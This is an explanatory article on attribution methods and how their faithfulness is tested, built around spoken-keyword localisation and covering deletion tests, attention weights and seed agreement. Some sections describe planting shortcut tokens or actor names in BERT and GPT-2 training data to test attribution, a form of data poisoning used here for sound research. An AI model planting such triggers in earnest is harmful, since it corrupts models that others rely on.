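# How well attribution methods find the input evidence a model uses, and why co-occurring words confound them

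## Attribution and the task of finding a spoken keyword

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The parts may be words in a text, pixels in a picture or stretches of a recording. Most people see these scores as a heatmap, a copy of the input with the high-scoring parts in a strong colour. Attribution is usually used to answer practical questions, such as why a summary contains an invented fact or which part of a request triggered a harmful reply.

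For text, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) formally defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, a chosen set of pieces of that input and an output, and returns one real number per piece. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives an example where the scores depend on which pieces are chosen. Given the instruction to translate "The dog is black" into French, a language model produces "Le chien est noir". If only the words of the instruction can receive scores for "noir", "black" scores highest. But the model produces its output piece by piece, so "Le chien est" is already part of its input when it produces "noir". If those words can also receive scores, most of the total moves to them because they help to predict what comes next, even though the model, the sentence and the attribution method are the same. Nguyen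 concludes that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until someone states which question it answers.

Audio does not come divided into units that can be scored. Speech models commonly take in 16,000 values per second, and Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* that scoring every value produces tens of thousands of scores for a few seconds of speech, which are noisy and hard to interpret. One remedy is to score whole spoken words. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) did this for the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", which a speech classifier had correctly sorted into an action (increase), an object (heat) and a location (bedroom). They silenced each word in turn and measured how far the probability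 of each correct answer fell. Silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location by 0.997. Silencing "up" lowered the probability of the action the most, by 0.545, followed by "the" at 0.260 and "turn" at 0.250. The score for "the" is odd and may be partly due to forced alignment, described below.

### Where the word is and what the model used

People often use a single heatmap of a recording to answer two different questions: where a certain word is, and which part of the recording the model relied on. The answers coincide for "bedroom" in the command above, which makes it easy to forget that the questions are different.

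The part of a recording that a network uses to detect a keyword may not be the part where the keyword is spoken. In *Keyword localisation in untranscribed speech using visually grounded speech models*, Olaleye, Oneață and Kamper (2022) trained networks to find spoken keywords. When they queried a network with "ocean", it often returned the location of "surfer". Suppose the caption is "a surfer rides a wave in the ocean", and the network gives "ocean" a high probability whenever a recording contains "surfer", while the sound of "ocean" itself makes little difference. An attribution that points at "surfer" then describes the network correctly but gives the wrong location for "ocean", while one that points at "ocean" does the reverse.

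Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relied on. Checking whether an attribution locates the right word is a different test, which requires marked evidence, the words or time spans that people or the makers of a dataset have labelled as correct. A mismatch with the marked evidence is hard to interpret by itself. The network may have relied on the wrong word and the attribution shows this accurately, or the network may have relied on the right word and the attribution method failed. A match is not conclusive either, because the attribution may point to the marked word even though the network relied on something else.

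Sometimes there is no spoken keyword to locate. Kamper, Shakhnarovich and Livescu (2017), in *Semantic speech retrieval with a visually grounded model of untranscribed speech*, built a forerunner of these keyword networks and used it to search recordings by meaning. For the query "children", the top recording was "a group of young boys playing soccer", which four of five human judges accepted as relevant. Nobody says "children" in that recording, but one can still ask what in the sound produced the high score.

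Which question matters depends on the user. One use Olaleye and colleagues have in mind is searching recordings of an endangered language for a word. A linguist doing this needs to find the word itself and has little use for a faithful account of why the network confused it with another. A faithful account matters to someone checking whether a model is right for the right reasons.

### The recordings and their labels

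The keyword task combines detection, which is deciding whether a word occurs in an utterance (one recorded caption), with localisation, which is finding where it occurs. Olaleye and colleagues wanted to do both without transcripts, since only a fraction of the world's languages have enough transcribed speech to train an ordinary speech recogniser, and some have no written form. They ran the experiments in English, though, where transcripts exist to check the answers.

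Their recordings are spoken captions from Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 photographs, mostly of people and animals doing things, with five written captions each. The speech researchers David Harwath and James Glass paid crowd workers to read the captions aloud. Olaleye's 2023 dissertation, *Visually Grounded Keyword Detection and Localisation for Low-Resource Languages*, which includes the same experiments, gives the total as 40,000 utterances by 183 speakers, or about 36 hours of speech. The experiments use 30,000 utterances for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for the final test. No photograph appears in more than one of these groups, though speakers do.

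The vocabulary has 67 words. Kamper and colleagues drew 70 at random from the training transcripts, leaving out function words such as "the", then dropped three because their human judges agreed very poorly about what counted as relevant. Some of the remaining words name things a camera can see, such as "beach", "snow" and "car", and some name colours, such as "red" and "yellow". Others, such as "air", "top" and "little", are much harder to point at in a picture. "Dogs" is a keyword but "dog" is not, so a network that responds to either form will make mistakes.

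None of the training labels includes a time. They are weak labels, which indicate what an example contains but not where. Olaleye and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one for each of two kinds of weak label.

Word-list labels come from the transcript. Each keyword's label is 1 if the word occurs in the caption and 0 if it does not. The labels don't record the order, position or number of occurrences of the words, so researchers also call them bag-of-words labels.

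Image-derived labels can be made without transcribing the recordings. An image classifier estimates the probability that each keyword fits the photograph a spoken caption describes, and the speech network is trained to predict these probabilities from the recording. Kamper and colleagues had trained the classifier on about 106,000 other photographs with written captions, to predict which of the 1,000 most common content words a picture's captions contain. The method therefore relies on written text, but not on any text for the spoken captions or their photographs. Once trained, the speech network needs only the audio.

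Image-derived labels are also weak because they can be wrong about which words a recording contains. A speaker leaves out many things that the photograph shows, and may also use words for things it doesn't show, such as "camera" in "a girl is posing in front of the camera". Since the labels depend only on the photograph, all five recordings that describe it have identical labels, whatever words the speakers used. A network could therefore learn to connect "ocean" with "surfer", because a picture of a surfer usually shows the sea and so has a high label for "ocean" even if the speaker never says the word.

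The word-list version therefore serves as a comparison, showing how well a method does when the labels lack times but are otherwise correct. The gap between the two versions shows how much performance is lost by getting labels from pictures. Olaleye and colleagues caution that this comparison may set too high a standard, because even a perfect image classifier would not reproduce the word lists. It would find objects that no speaker mentioned and miss spoken words that the pictures don't show.

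### From a recording to a predicted location

The network receives the utterance as a series of frames, each a short list of numbers that summarises the sound over a few hundredths of a second. It then processes the frames in three stages.

The encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the frames into a sequence of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each time step. Each vector also reflects the surrounding sound. In the encoder without intermediate pooling, the layer widths add up to a window of 59 frames, or roughly 0.6 seconds at a typical 100 frames a second, so a vector can carry information from a neighbouring word.

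Pooling over time then merges the $T$ vectors into one. This step is necessary because utterances differ in length while the number of outputs is fixed. The simplest kind, max pooling, keeps the largest value each feature reaches anywhere in the utterance, but not when it occurred.

The classifier turns the merged vector into a score for each keyword, and a sigmoid function squeezes each score into a probability between 0 and 1. The 67 probabilities need not add up to one, since a caption can contain several keywords or none. (The versions with attention take one keyword at a time as a query and output a single probability for it.)

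Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the labels. For one keyword $w$ in one utterance, with label $y_w$ and predicted probability $\hat{y}_w$, the loss is

$$L = -\left[\, y_w \log \hat{y}_w + (1 - y_w)\log(1 - \hat{y}_w) \,\right],$$

and training minimises its average over all keywords and utterances. Suppose the image classifier gives "ocean" a label of 0.9. A prediction of 0.1 then costs about 2.08, and a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.33, the lowest value possible for that label. Time does not appear anywhere in the formula. A network that reaches 0.9 because of the sound of "surfer" has exactly the same loss as one that reaches 0.9 because of the sound of "ocean".

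To get a location out of such a network, one needs a score $\alpha_{w,t}$ for every keyword $w$ and every time $t$. The predicted location is simply the time with the highest score:

$$\tau_w = \arg\max_t \, \alpha_{w,t}.$$

The prediction counts as correct if this point falls between the true start and end of the word. Olaleye, van Niekerk and Kamper (2020), in *Towards Localisation of Keywords in Speech Using Weak Supervision*, give the example of an utterance in which "snow" runs from frame 160 to frame 200. A peak outside that range counts as a miss, however close it is.

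Olaleye gives two reasons for predicting a single point rather than a whole interval. Exact intervals are difficult even for models trained on transcripts, and most of the methods would need an extra step to group high-scoring moments into an interval, which would make the methods harder to compare. But because every list of scores has a maximum, the single-point rule returns a location even for a word that nobody said. The researchers therefore test localisation in two ways. The oracle test uses only utterances that contain the keyword, so detection cannot go wrong. In the test they call actual localisation, the network must first give the keyword a probability above 0.5, and a keyword that it fails to detect counts as a failed localisation.

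### True word boundaries from forced alignment

The word boundaries in the 40,000 captions come from forced alignment, which automatically matches a known transcript to its recording. The alignment is "forced" because the words are fixed in advance and only their timing has to be found. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) write in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* that an aligner needs at least a pronunciation dictionary and an acoustic model. The dictionary turns each word of the transcript into a sequence of speech sounds, and the acoustic model estimates how well each short slice of audio fits each sound. A search then finds the best way to assign the slices to the sounds while keeping the sounds in transcript order. A word boundary is the point where the assignment changes from the last sound of one word to the first sound of the next.

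The boundaries are good but not exact. McAuliffe and colleagues compared the output of aligners with hand-corrected boundaries in English. The current version of the Montreal Forced Aligner, the most widely used tool, had an average error at word boundaries of about 20 milliseconds in read speech and 22 in conversation, compared with 27 to 28 for the original version. Human transcribers differ from one another by a similar amount. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a study of conversational English in which four transcribers placed word boundaries 26 milliseconds apart on average. The word "snow" in the example above lasts about 400 milliseconds at a hundred frames a second, so errors of this size matter only near its edges. Olaleye and colleagues show an utterance in which the highest score for "boy" falls at the boundary with the next word, "in", and counts as a miss. They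 suspect that the alignment may be to blame.

WhisperX, the program Pastor and colleagues used to get word times when a dataset had none, is less precise. In the comparison by McAuliffe and colleagues, its word starts were off by about 110 milliseconds on average. This may explain the odd score of "the" in "Turn up the bedroom heat". If the boundary before "the" was too early, silencing "the" would also have silenced the end of "up".

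The keyword task uses the aligned word boundaries only to grade answers, not to train the networks. The boundaries show where a word occurs in a recording, but no comparable tool shows which part of the recording a network relied on.

### Four sources of scores

The localisation methods differ in where the scores $\alpha_{w,t}$ come from. An attention layer pools the encoder's vectors as a weighted average, and the weight of each time step can serve as its score. Masking hides one stretch of the recording, or everything except that stretch, and takes the score from the resulting output. Grad-CAM, the gradient method considered here, calculates how strongly small changes in the network's internal features would change the output, and weights those features accordingly. Frame scores are read directly from the last layer before pooling, which must have one value for every keyword at every time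 step. Masking works with any trained detector and Grad-CAM with any convolutional one, but attention weights and frame scores exist only in networks with the matching architecture.

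## How to test whether an attribution is right

No tool shows directly what a model relied on, so researchers have to test attributions indirectly. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that most audio studies still judge attributions by looking at the heatmaps instead of testing them, although different methods often highlight different parts of a recording for the same model. Methods also disagree on text and images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

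Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are right, because methods built on similar mathematics can easily share the same errors. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, split the internal state of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into thousands of features. Three attribution methods scored 116 of these features for their influence on a small classifier attached to GPT-2 that judged film reviews. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They then changed each feature and measured how much GPT-2's output moved, and the rankings correlated with these effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the methods explained the classifier while the effects came from GPT-2's own output.

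### Agreement with marked evidence

The simplest test compares the scores with marked evidence. The hit rate is the share of examples in which the highest-scoring moment falls inside the marked span, as in the keyword task. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the whole ranking. It is the probability that a random segment from inside the marked span has a higher score than a random segment from outside. With $M$ for the marked segments, $U$ for the others and $a_i$ for the score of segment $i$,

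$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|U|} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \in U} \mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j],$$

where a tie counts as one half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An attribution can score well on AUROC and still count as a miss in the hit rate. Suppose a recording has 20 segments, the keyword fills four of them, and the attribution ranks those four second to fifth. Each keyword segment outranks 15 of the 16 others, so the AUROC is 60/64, or about 0.94. But the top-ranked segment lies outside the keyword, so the attribution counts as a miss.

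A hit rate is also hard to interpret without the rate that random pointing would achieve. In *XSQ-AST* (2026), 40 listeners highlighted the artefacts they heard in synthetic speech. The moment that each attribution method scored highest fell within the top half of the listener-highlighted time bins in 70% and 73.3% of samples for two attention-based methods, and in 60% for a version of Grad-CAM. If that region covered about half of a typical recording, random pointing would hit it about 50% of the time, and Grad-CAM's 60% would be only slightly better.

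Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, obtained much better results on a task close to keyword localisation. They trained a network to detect the word "little" in audiobook recordings, using 500 recordings with the word and 500 without, and no time labels. They silenced random stretches of each test recording, or replaced them with noise, and used the changes in the output to estimate how much each 100-millisecond segment mattered. Every variant they tried had an average AUROC of almost 1. The labels were correct, and "little" can appear next to almost any noun, so the network probably had no better cue than the word itself.

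As Bolaños and colleagues state, this result assumes that everything the model needs lies inside the marked span and that every part of the span matters. They expected the second assumption to fail in a test with drum sounds, because a hit starts loud and then fades almost to silence. When they counted only the first 0.25 seconds of each marked hit, the best method's average AUROC rose to nearly 1, so the overlong spans had lowered the scores. The order of the methods stayed the same.

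A failure of the first assumption is more serious. Bolaños and colleagues tried to guard against it by testing only recordings that the model classified correctly, since a model that makes a mistake may have used something outside the span. But a model can also reach the correct answer using evidence outside the span, as with "ocean" and "surfer", and the test then penalises a faithful attribution.

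People's markings can also be incomplete. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In some, the annotators had marked enough to justify the answer but not everything that supported it, so a method could lose points for finding real evidence that nobody had marked. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller markings for part of the data. They call an explanation "plausible" if it agrees with people's markings, and "faithful" only if it passes tests of the model's own behaviour.

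### Deletion and keep-only tests

Deletion and keep-only tests need no marked evidence, because they compare the attribution with the model's own behaviour. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer for the full input $x$, and let $E_k$ be the $k$ segments with the highest scores. A deletion test hides $E_k$, and a keep-only test hides everything else. The usual names for the two results are comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

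$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = p(x) - p(x \setminus E_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = p(x) - p(E_k).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, since hiding important segments should lower the probability, and low sufficiency, since those segments should support the answer by themselves. Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both. The choice of $k$ is arbitrary, so researchers often average over several values. They may also add segments one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and record after each step how similar the output is to the output for the full input. The average similarity over all steps is the area under the insertion curve.

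Hiding a fifth of a recording may hurt a model whichever fifth it is. The natural control is to hide the same number of randomly chosen segments, $R_k$, and to count only the extra damage:

$$p(x \setminus R_k) - p(x \setminus E_k).$$

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deleted the 10% of words ranked highest by each of three methods: attention weights; integrated gradients, which averages the output's sensitivity to the input along a path from an empty input to the real one; and LIME, which hides many random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for attention, 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.38 for LIME, against 0.01 for random words. On yes-or-no questions about longer passages, the scores were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.09, again against 0.01 for random words, so integrated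 gradients did clearly better than chance on the reviews but barely better on the questions.

The control has to match the amount of hidden material as well as the number of pieces. In speech, silencing "surfer" removes far more sound than silencing "a". Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a less obvious version of this problem in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so it does well in these keep-only tests whether or not its ranking is good. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With the correction, no method did best in all of their keep-only tests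 on the language models Llama and Mistral.

#### Inputs unlike the training data

A more serious objection is that a sentence with words hidden, or a recording that cuts to silence in the middle of a phrase, is unlike anything in the training data. In a common form of this argument, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether the probability fell because the model lost information or because the input was strange. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this is not quite right, because for one trained model, hiding the words is clearly what changed the output. The paper objects instead that the size of the change depends on things the model never learned.

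They illustrate this with a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To test an explanation, one replaces the word with a mask token that the model never saw in training. The model's answer for that token therefore depends largely on its random starting values and on settings that the designer chose for other reasons. Every importance score for this model is the difference between its answer for a real word and this near-arbitrary answer. People expect such a score to show what the model learned from data, but part of it reflects how the model happened to be initialised.

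Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of each training example with most of its words hidden and the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and made the models much more robust when words were missing. On one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness that a random search could find fell from 56 points for ordinary models to 32 for models trained this way. Much of the original score had apparently come from the ordinary models' erratic behaviour on strange inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining faithfulness to require both that an attribution predict the effects of hiding parts of the input and that the model have been trained on inputs with such parts hidden. Developers have to plan for this before training, because retraining an existing model on masked inputs produces a different model,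 which may rely on different evidence.

Hsia and colleagues showed that these scores can be inflated without improving the explanations. They added a wrapper to a classifier that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The wrapper returns the classifier's normal answer for complete texts, full confidence for the highlighted words alone, and zero confidence for texts without them. Suppose the classifier is 70% sure that a review is positive, and 40% sure once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.3, and the wrapper raises it to 0.7 by changing the 40% to zero. On the film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness for attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without the wrapper. Such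 a wrapper is unlikely to be built by accident, but it proves that two models can behave identically on every real input and still get very different scores.

#### Judging masking by masking

Deletion tests also favour attribution methods that work by deletion. Masked-out scoring measures how much the probability falls when only one segment is hidden, which is comprehensiveness with $k = 1$. The segment with the highest masked-out score therefore always gets the best possible result in a one-segment deletion test. Masked-in scoring, which keeps only one segment, has the same guaranteed advantage in a one-segment keep-only test. Neither guarantee holds for larger sets, because segments can interact, but masking methods still have an advantage over attention weights or gradients.

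Using the test itself as the method takes this advantage to its limit. Hase and colleagues tried a random search, which draws many random sets of words, tests each one and keeps the best. With the same number of model runs, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a neural network to produce image attributions with the largest possible area under the insertion curve. This is a principled way to get good attributions if one accepts the curve as a measure of faithfulness, a condition they acknowledge in their title. They also report good results on other measures, which matter because a high score on the curve the network was trained to maximise is little evidence of anything else.

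The circularity is harmless to someone who only wants to know what would happen if a certain word were missing, because masking measures that. It matters when researchers use deletion scores to rank masking against other kinds of attribution, or to decide what the model relied on in the intact input. Bolaños and colleagues compared the two kinds of test. On the drum sounds, a method based on Shapley values (a segment's average effect over all orders of adding segments) ranked first in the deletion test and last by AUROC against the marked hits. Deletion scores are also too low when an input contains the same evidence twice, because the model can still use the other copy.

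### Planted evidence

Another approach is to decide in advance what the model will rely on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They used two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the examples, inserted invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data at random positions in the copies, and set the copies' labels by a rule. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger.

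Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In another, a token determines the label only if a certain second token is also present. In the last, two tokens always appear together and their order determines the label. They also scattered single tokens from the two-token rules through ordinary examples, without changing the labels, to keep the models from treating every text with a strange token as special.

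Planting a rule does not guarantee that the model uses it, so they ran two checks. The model trained on the mixed data should be almost perfect on new examples labelled by the rule, and its lowest accuracy on any such test set was 99.7%. A model trained only on the original data should do no better than guessing on the same examples, and it got 50%. Together these results show that the inserted tokens were both necessary and sufficient for the right answers. An attribution method should therefore put them at the top. With $k$ planted tokens in an example, precision is the share of them among the $k$ highest scores:

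$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\text{top}_k \cap \text{planted}|}{k}.$$

The table gives the average precision on the longer film reviews for an LSTM classifier, which reads a text word by word, and a BERT classifier, which is a transformer. "Gradient length" measures how sensitive the output is to each word, and "gradient × input" multiplies that sensitivity by the values that represent the word.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
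|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For the LSTM, all four methods found the token when the rule depended on only one, but none was reliable when it depended on two. Gradient length, which earlier researchers had sometimes dismissed as too simple, was the best method for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM's two-token rules. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut the precision for BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. This fits the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because only the unknown-word token had occurred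 in the training data. All the figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences are weak evidence.

Planted evidence gives a clearer right answer than any other test, but the case is artificial. The planted tokens were unlike any real word and predicted the label perfectly. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested GPT-2 with a subtler cue, the names of real actors. They inserted the names into film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained such a name. Putting the actor from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, so the model relied partly on the name and partly on the rest of the text. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the model predicted the label associated with the name every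 time.

Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could be used to tell planted names from random ones. They compared integrated gradients, LIME, and their new method, which traces the output of certain attention heads back to the input words. LIME and the new method both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did, and the new method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores than LIME. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so other kinds of shortcut would be a fairer test.

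Bolaños and colleagues ran a similar test on speech. They added coughs at random points to recordings of actors, but only those in which the actor sounded happy, and trained a model to recognise emotions. The model's AUROC for recognising happiness rose from 0.76 to 0.94, which shows that it had learned to use the coughs. Their attribution method located the coughs with an average AUROC of 0.92. They also applied it to a model trained without the added coughs. For the same recording, the highest scores then fell on the word "great", and the cough received only a little importance. Only the model had changed, so a method that simply highlights loud or unusual sounds would have pointed at the cough both times.

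Evidence missing from an input may be harder to find than evidence added to it. Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. They then checked whether attribution scores identified the internal features of GPT-2 that the edit had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 for additions and 0.52, close to chance, for deletions.

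None of these experiments reproduces the difficulty with "ocean" and "surfer". Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens at random, and the planted coughs did not regularly occur with any particular word either. A method that finds a cough among words may still fail to separate two words that nearly always occur together.

### Agreement between training runs

An attribution method should give consistent results. To test this, Shen and colleagues trained the same speech model several times, changing only the random seed, and compared the attributions for the same recordings. They call this consistency reliability and distinguish it from validity, which is close to faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the first fifth of every recording would be perfectly reliable, but it wouldn't show which evidence the model uses.

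They started from wav2vec2, a network that had learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings, and trained it further with nine seeds on three tasks. For gender and speaker identification they used 12,040 recordings by 40 people. For intent classification they used spoken commands like "Turn up the bedroom heat", treating the action, object and location as separate subtasks. Accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9%, and the nine models gave the same answer to almost every recording.

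Shen and colleagues tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation, which is masked-out scoring under another name. For every pair of models $i$ and $j$ they computed the seed agreement, the share of the top 20% of positions that the two attributions had in common:

$$\text{seed agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|T_i(n) \cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}.$$

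Here $T_i(n)$ is the set of top-scoring positions for model $i$ on recording $n$, and $N$ is the number of recordings. Nine models give 36 pairs. Two unrelated rankings would share about 20% of their top positions by chance, and Shen and colleagues measured this baseline by shuffling the scores.

When the methods scored the input at fine resolution, most agreement values were below 0.6. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its agreement was below 0.5 for most tasks. Its best result was a median of about 0.7 for gender, with a wide spread. LIME was often barely above the shuffled baseline. Scoring the raw sound wave, a spectrogram or the output of the network's first layers made little difference. Averaging the fine scores over 20-millisecond frames or whole words didn't help either, which is surprising because averaging normally removes noise.

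The only change that made a large difference was having LIME and feature ablation hide whole words from the start, using boundaries from forced alignment. Agreement became much higher for intent classification, though less so for the location than for the action and the object, and did not become consistently high for gender or speaker. Hiding 10 milliseconds of a word barely affects the output, so scores for such short segments are probably mostly noise, and their average is a poor guide to the effect of removing the whole word. Using whole words also leaves less room for disagreement, since the top fifth of a five-word command is one word.

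Low agreement does not by itself show that a method is bad, because two models may use different evidence. Shen and colleagues assume that models with the same starting point and nearly perfect accuracy rely on comparable features. But a speaker's voice is present throughout a recording, so one model may identify the speaker by the vowels at the start while another uses the end. Faithful attributions for these models would disagree even if both models were always right. Shen and colleagues suggest that redundant cues may explain the results for gender and speaker, and perhaps the lower agreement for location. Another possible reason for the location result is that many commands, such as a request to turn up the volume, name no room, so no single word supports the answer.

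For intent classification, their own results strongly suggest that the low agreement for fine slices comes mainly from the methods. On the same commands, attributions agreed well across the nine models when LIME and feature ablation hid whole words, but poorly when the two methods hid tiny slices and averaged the scores by word. If the models had relied on different words, hiding whole words should have revealed it.

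For gender and speaker there is no such contrast, because no setting gave consistently high agreement, so both explanations remain open. One could separate them by hiding the stretch that scores highest for one model and checking whether that model's answer gets worse by more than another model's. If each model's answer gets worse mostly when its own top stretch is hidden, the models use different cues. If it makes no difference whose stretch is hidden, the attributions probably reflect noise.

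## Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the network already computes them to make its prediction. Although they are never negative and add up to one, a weight of 0.7 on one moment of a recording does not necessarily mean that this moment supplied 70% of the answer. The weight does not measure what the weighted vector contains, and the vector may contain information from another part of the recording.

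### Attention pooling in the keyword model

Olaleye and Kamper (2021), in *Attention-Based Keyword Localisation in Speech using Visual Grounding*, added attention to the keyword network, following an earlier system that searched for words in sign-language sentences. Their network keeps a table with one vector $q_w$ for each of the 67 keywords, and training adjusts these query vectors together with everything else. For a given keyword and recording, the network takes the dot product of the query vector with the encoder's vector at each time step:

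$$e_{w,t} = q_w \cdot h_t.$$

A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the encoder's vectors becomes a summary of the recording for this keyword:

$$\alpha_{w,t} = \frac{\exp(e_{w,t})}{\sum_{t'=1}^{T} \exp(e_{w,t'})}, \qquad c_w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{w,t}\, h_t.$$

One more hidden layer and a sigmoid convert $c_w$ into the probability that the recording contains the keyword. The predicted location is the time step with the largest weight. If a recording had three time steps with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, their exponentials would be about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights would be about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted location would be the first step.

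Since the training labels don't include when each word is spoken, the network may learn to put the weight for "ocean" on "surfer". Olaleye and Kamper show a similar case, in which the query "swimming" led to "backstroke". The weights also must add up to one even when nobody says the keyword in the recording, so a large weight is not a sign that the network has found anything.

To see why the largest weight need not mark the largest contribution, suppose that the layers after pooling did nothing but take the dot product of $c_w$ with a fixed vector $v$. The output would then split exactly into one contribution per time step, the weight multiplied by a value:

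$$v \cdot c_w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{w,t}\,(v \cdot h_t).$$

| Time step | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The output is 0.27, and about three quarters of it comes from the second step, but a heatmap of the weights would highlight the first. The contrast is sharper when a step is deleted and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one. The output falls to about 0.09 without the second step but rises to 0.67 without the first, because rescaling gives more weight to the second step, which has a higher value. A value can also be negative, and then a large weight marks evidence against the keyword.

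The real network has a nonlinear layer after pooling, so its output does not split up this neatly, but the weight and the effect can still differ in the same way. The weight depends on how well $h_t$ matches the query, while the effect depends on what the later layers compute from $h_t$. Training brings the two closer, since weight on a useless step dilutes the useful ones. But once the prediction is nearly right, moving the weight improves it little.

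### Context mixing

The weight $\alpha_{w,t}$ applies to the encoder's vector for time $t$, but that vector also contains information from other parts of the input. Researchers call this context mixing. The keyword network's window of about 0.6 seconds is longer than the word "snow" in the earlier example, so a large weight just after a word may well be due to the word itself.

In other encoders, a vector can depend on much more distant parts of the input. A recurrent network reads the input one step at a time and keeps a running summary, and in a transformer every position can draw on every other. Either kind could in principle copy the evidence for "ocean" into the silence at the end of the recording. A large weight on the silence would then correctly show which vector the network used, but it wouldn't help anyone find the word. Milder versions of this do occur. Serrano and Smith (2019),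 in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, cite work on machine translation in which recurrent encoders had shifted information about a word to a neighbouring position, so the attention was off by one word.

### The debate of 2019

Researchers in text processing had presented attention weights as explanations for several years before Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights agree with other measures of importance. Their main models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads each text in both directions. They ranked the words by attention, gradient and leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and class.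 On all datasets but one, gradients and leave-one-out agreed more closely than attention and leave-one-out did.

They then changed only the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and found very different sets for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. A diabetes task was an exception. When the model had predicted from a hospital record that the patient was diabetic, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such records strongly indicate diabetes.

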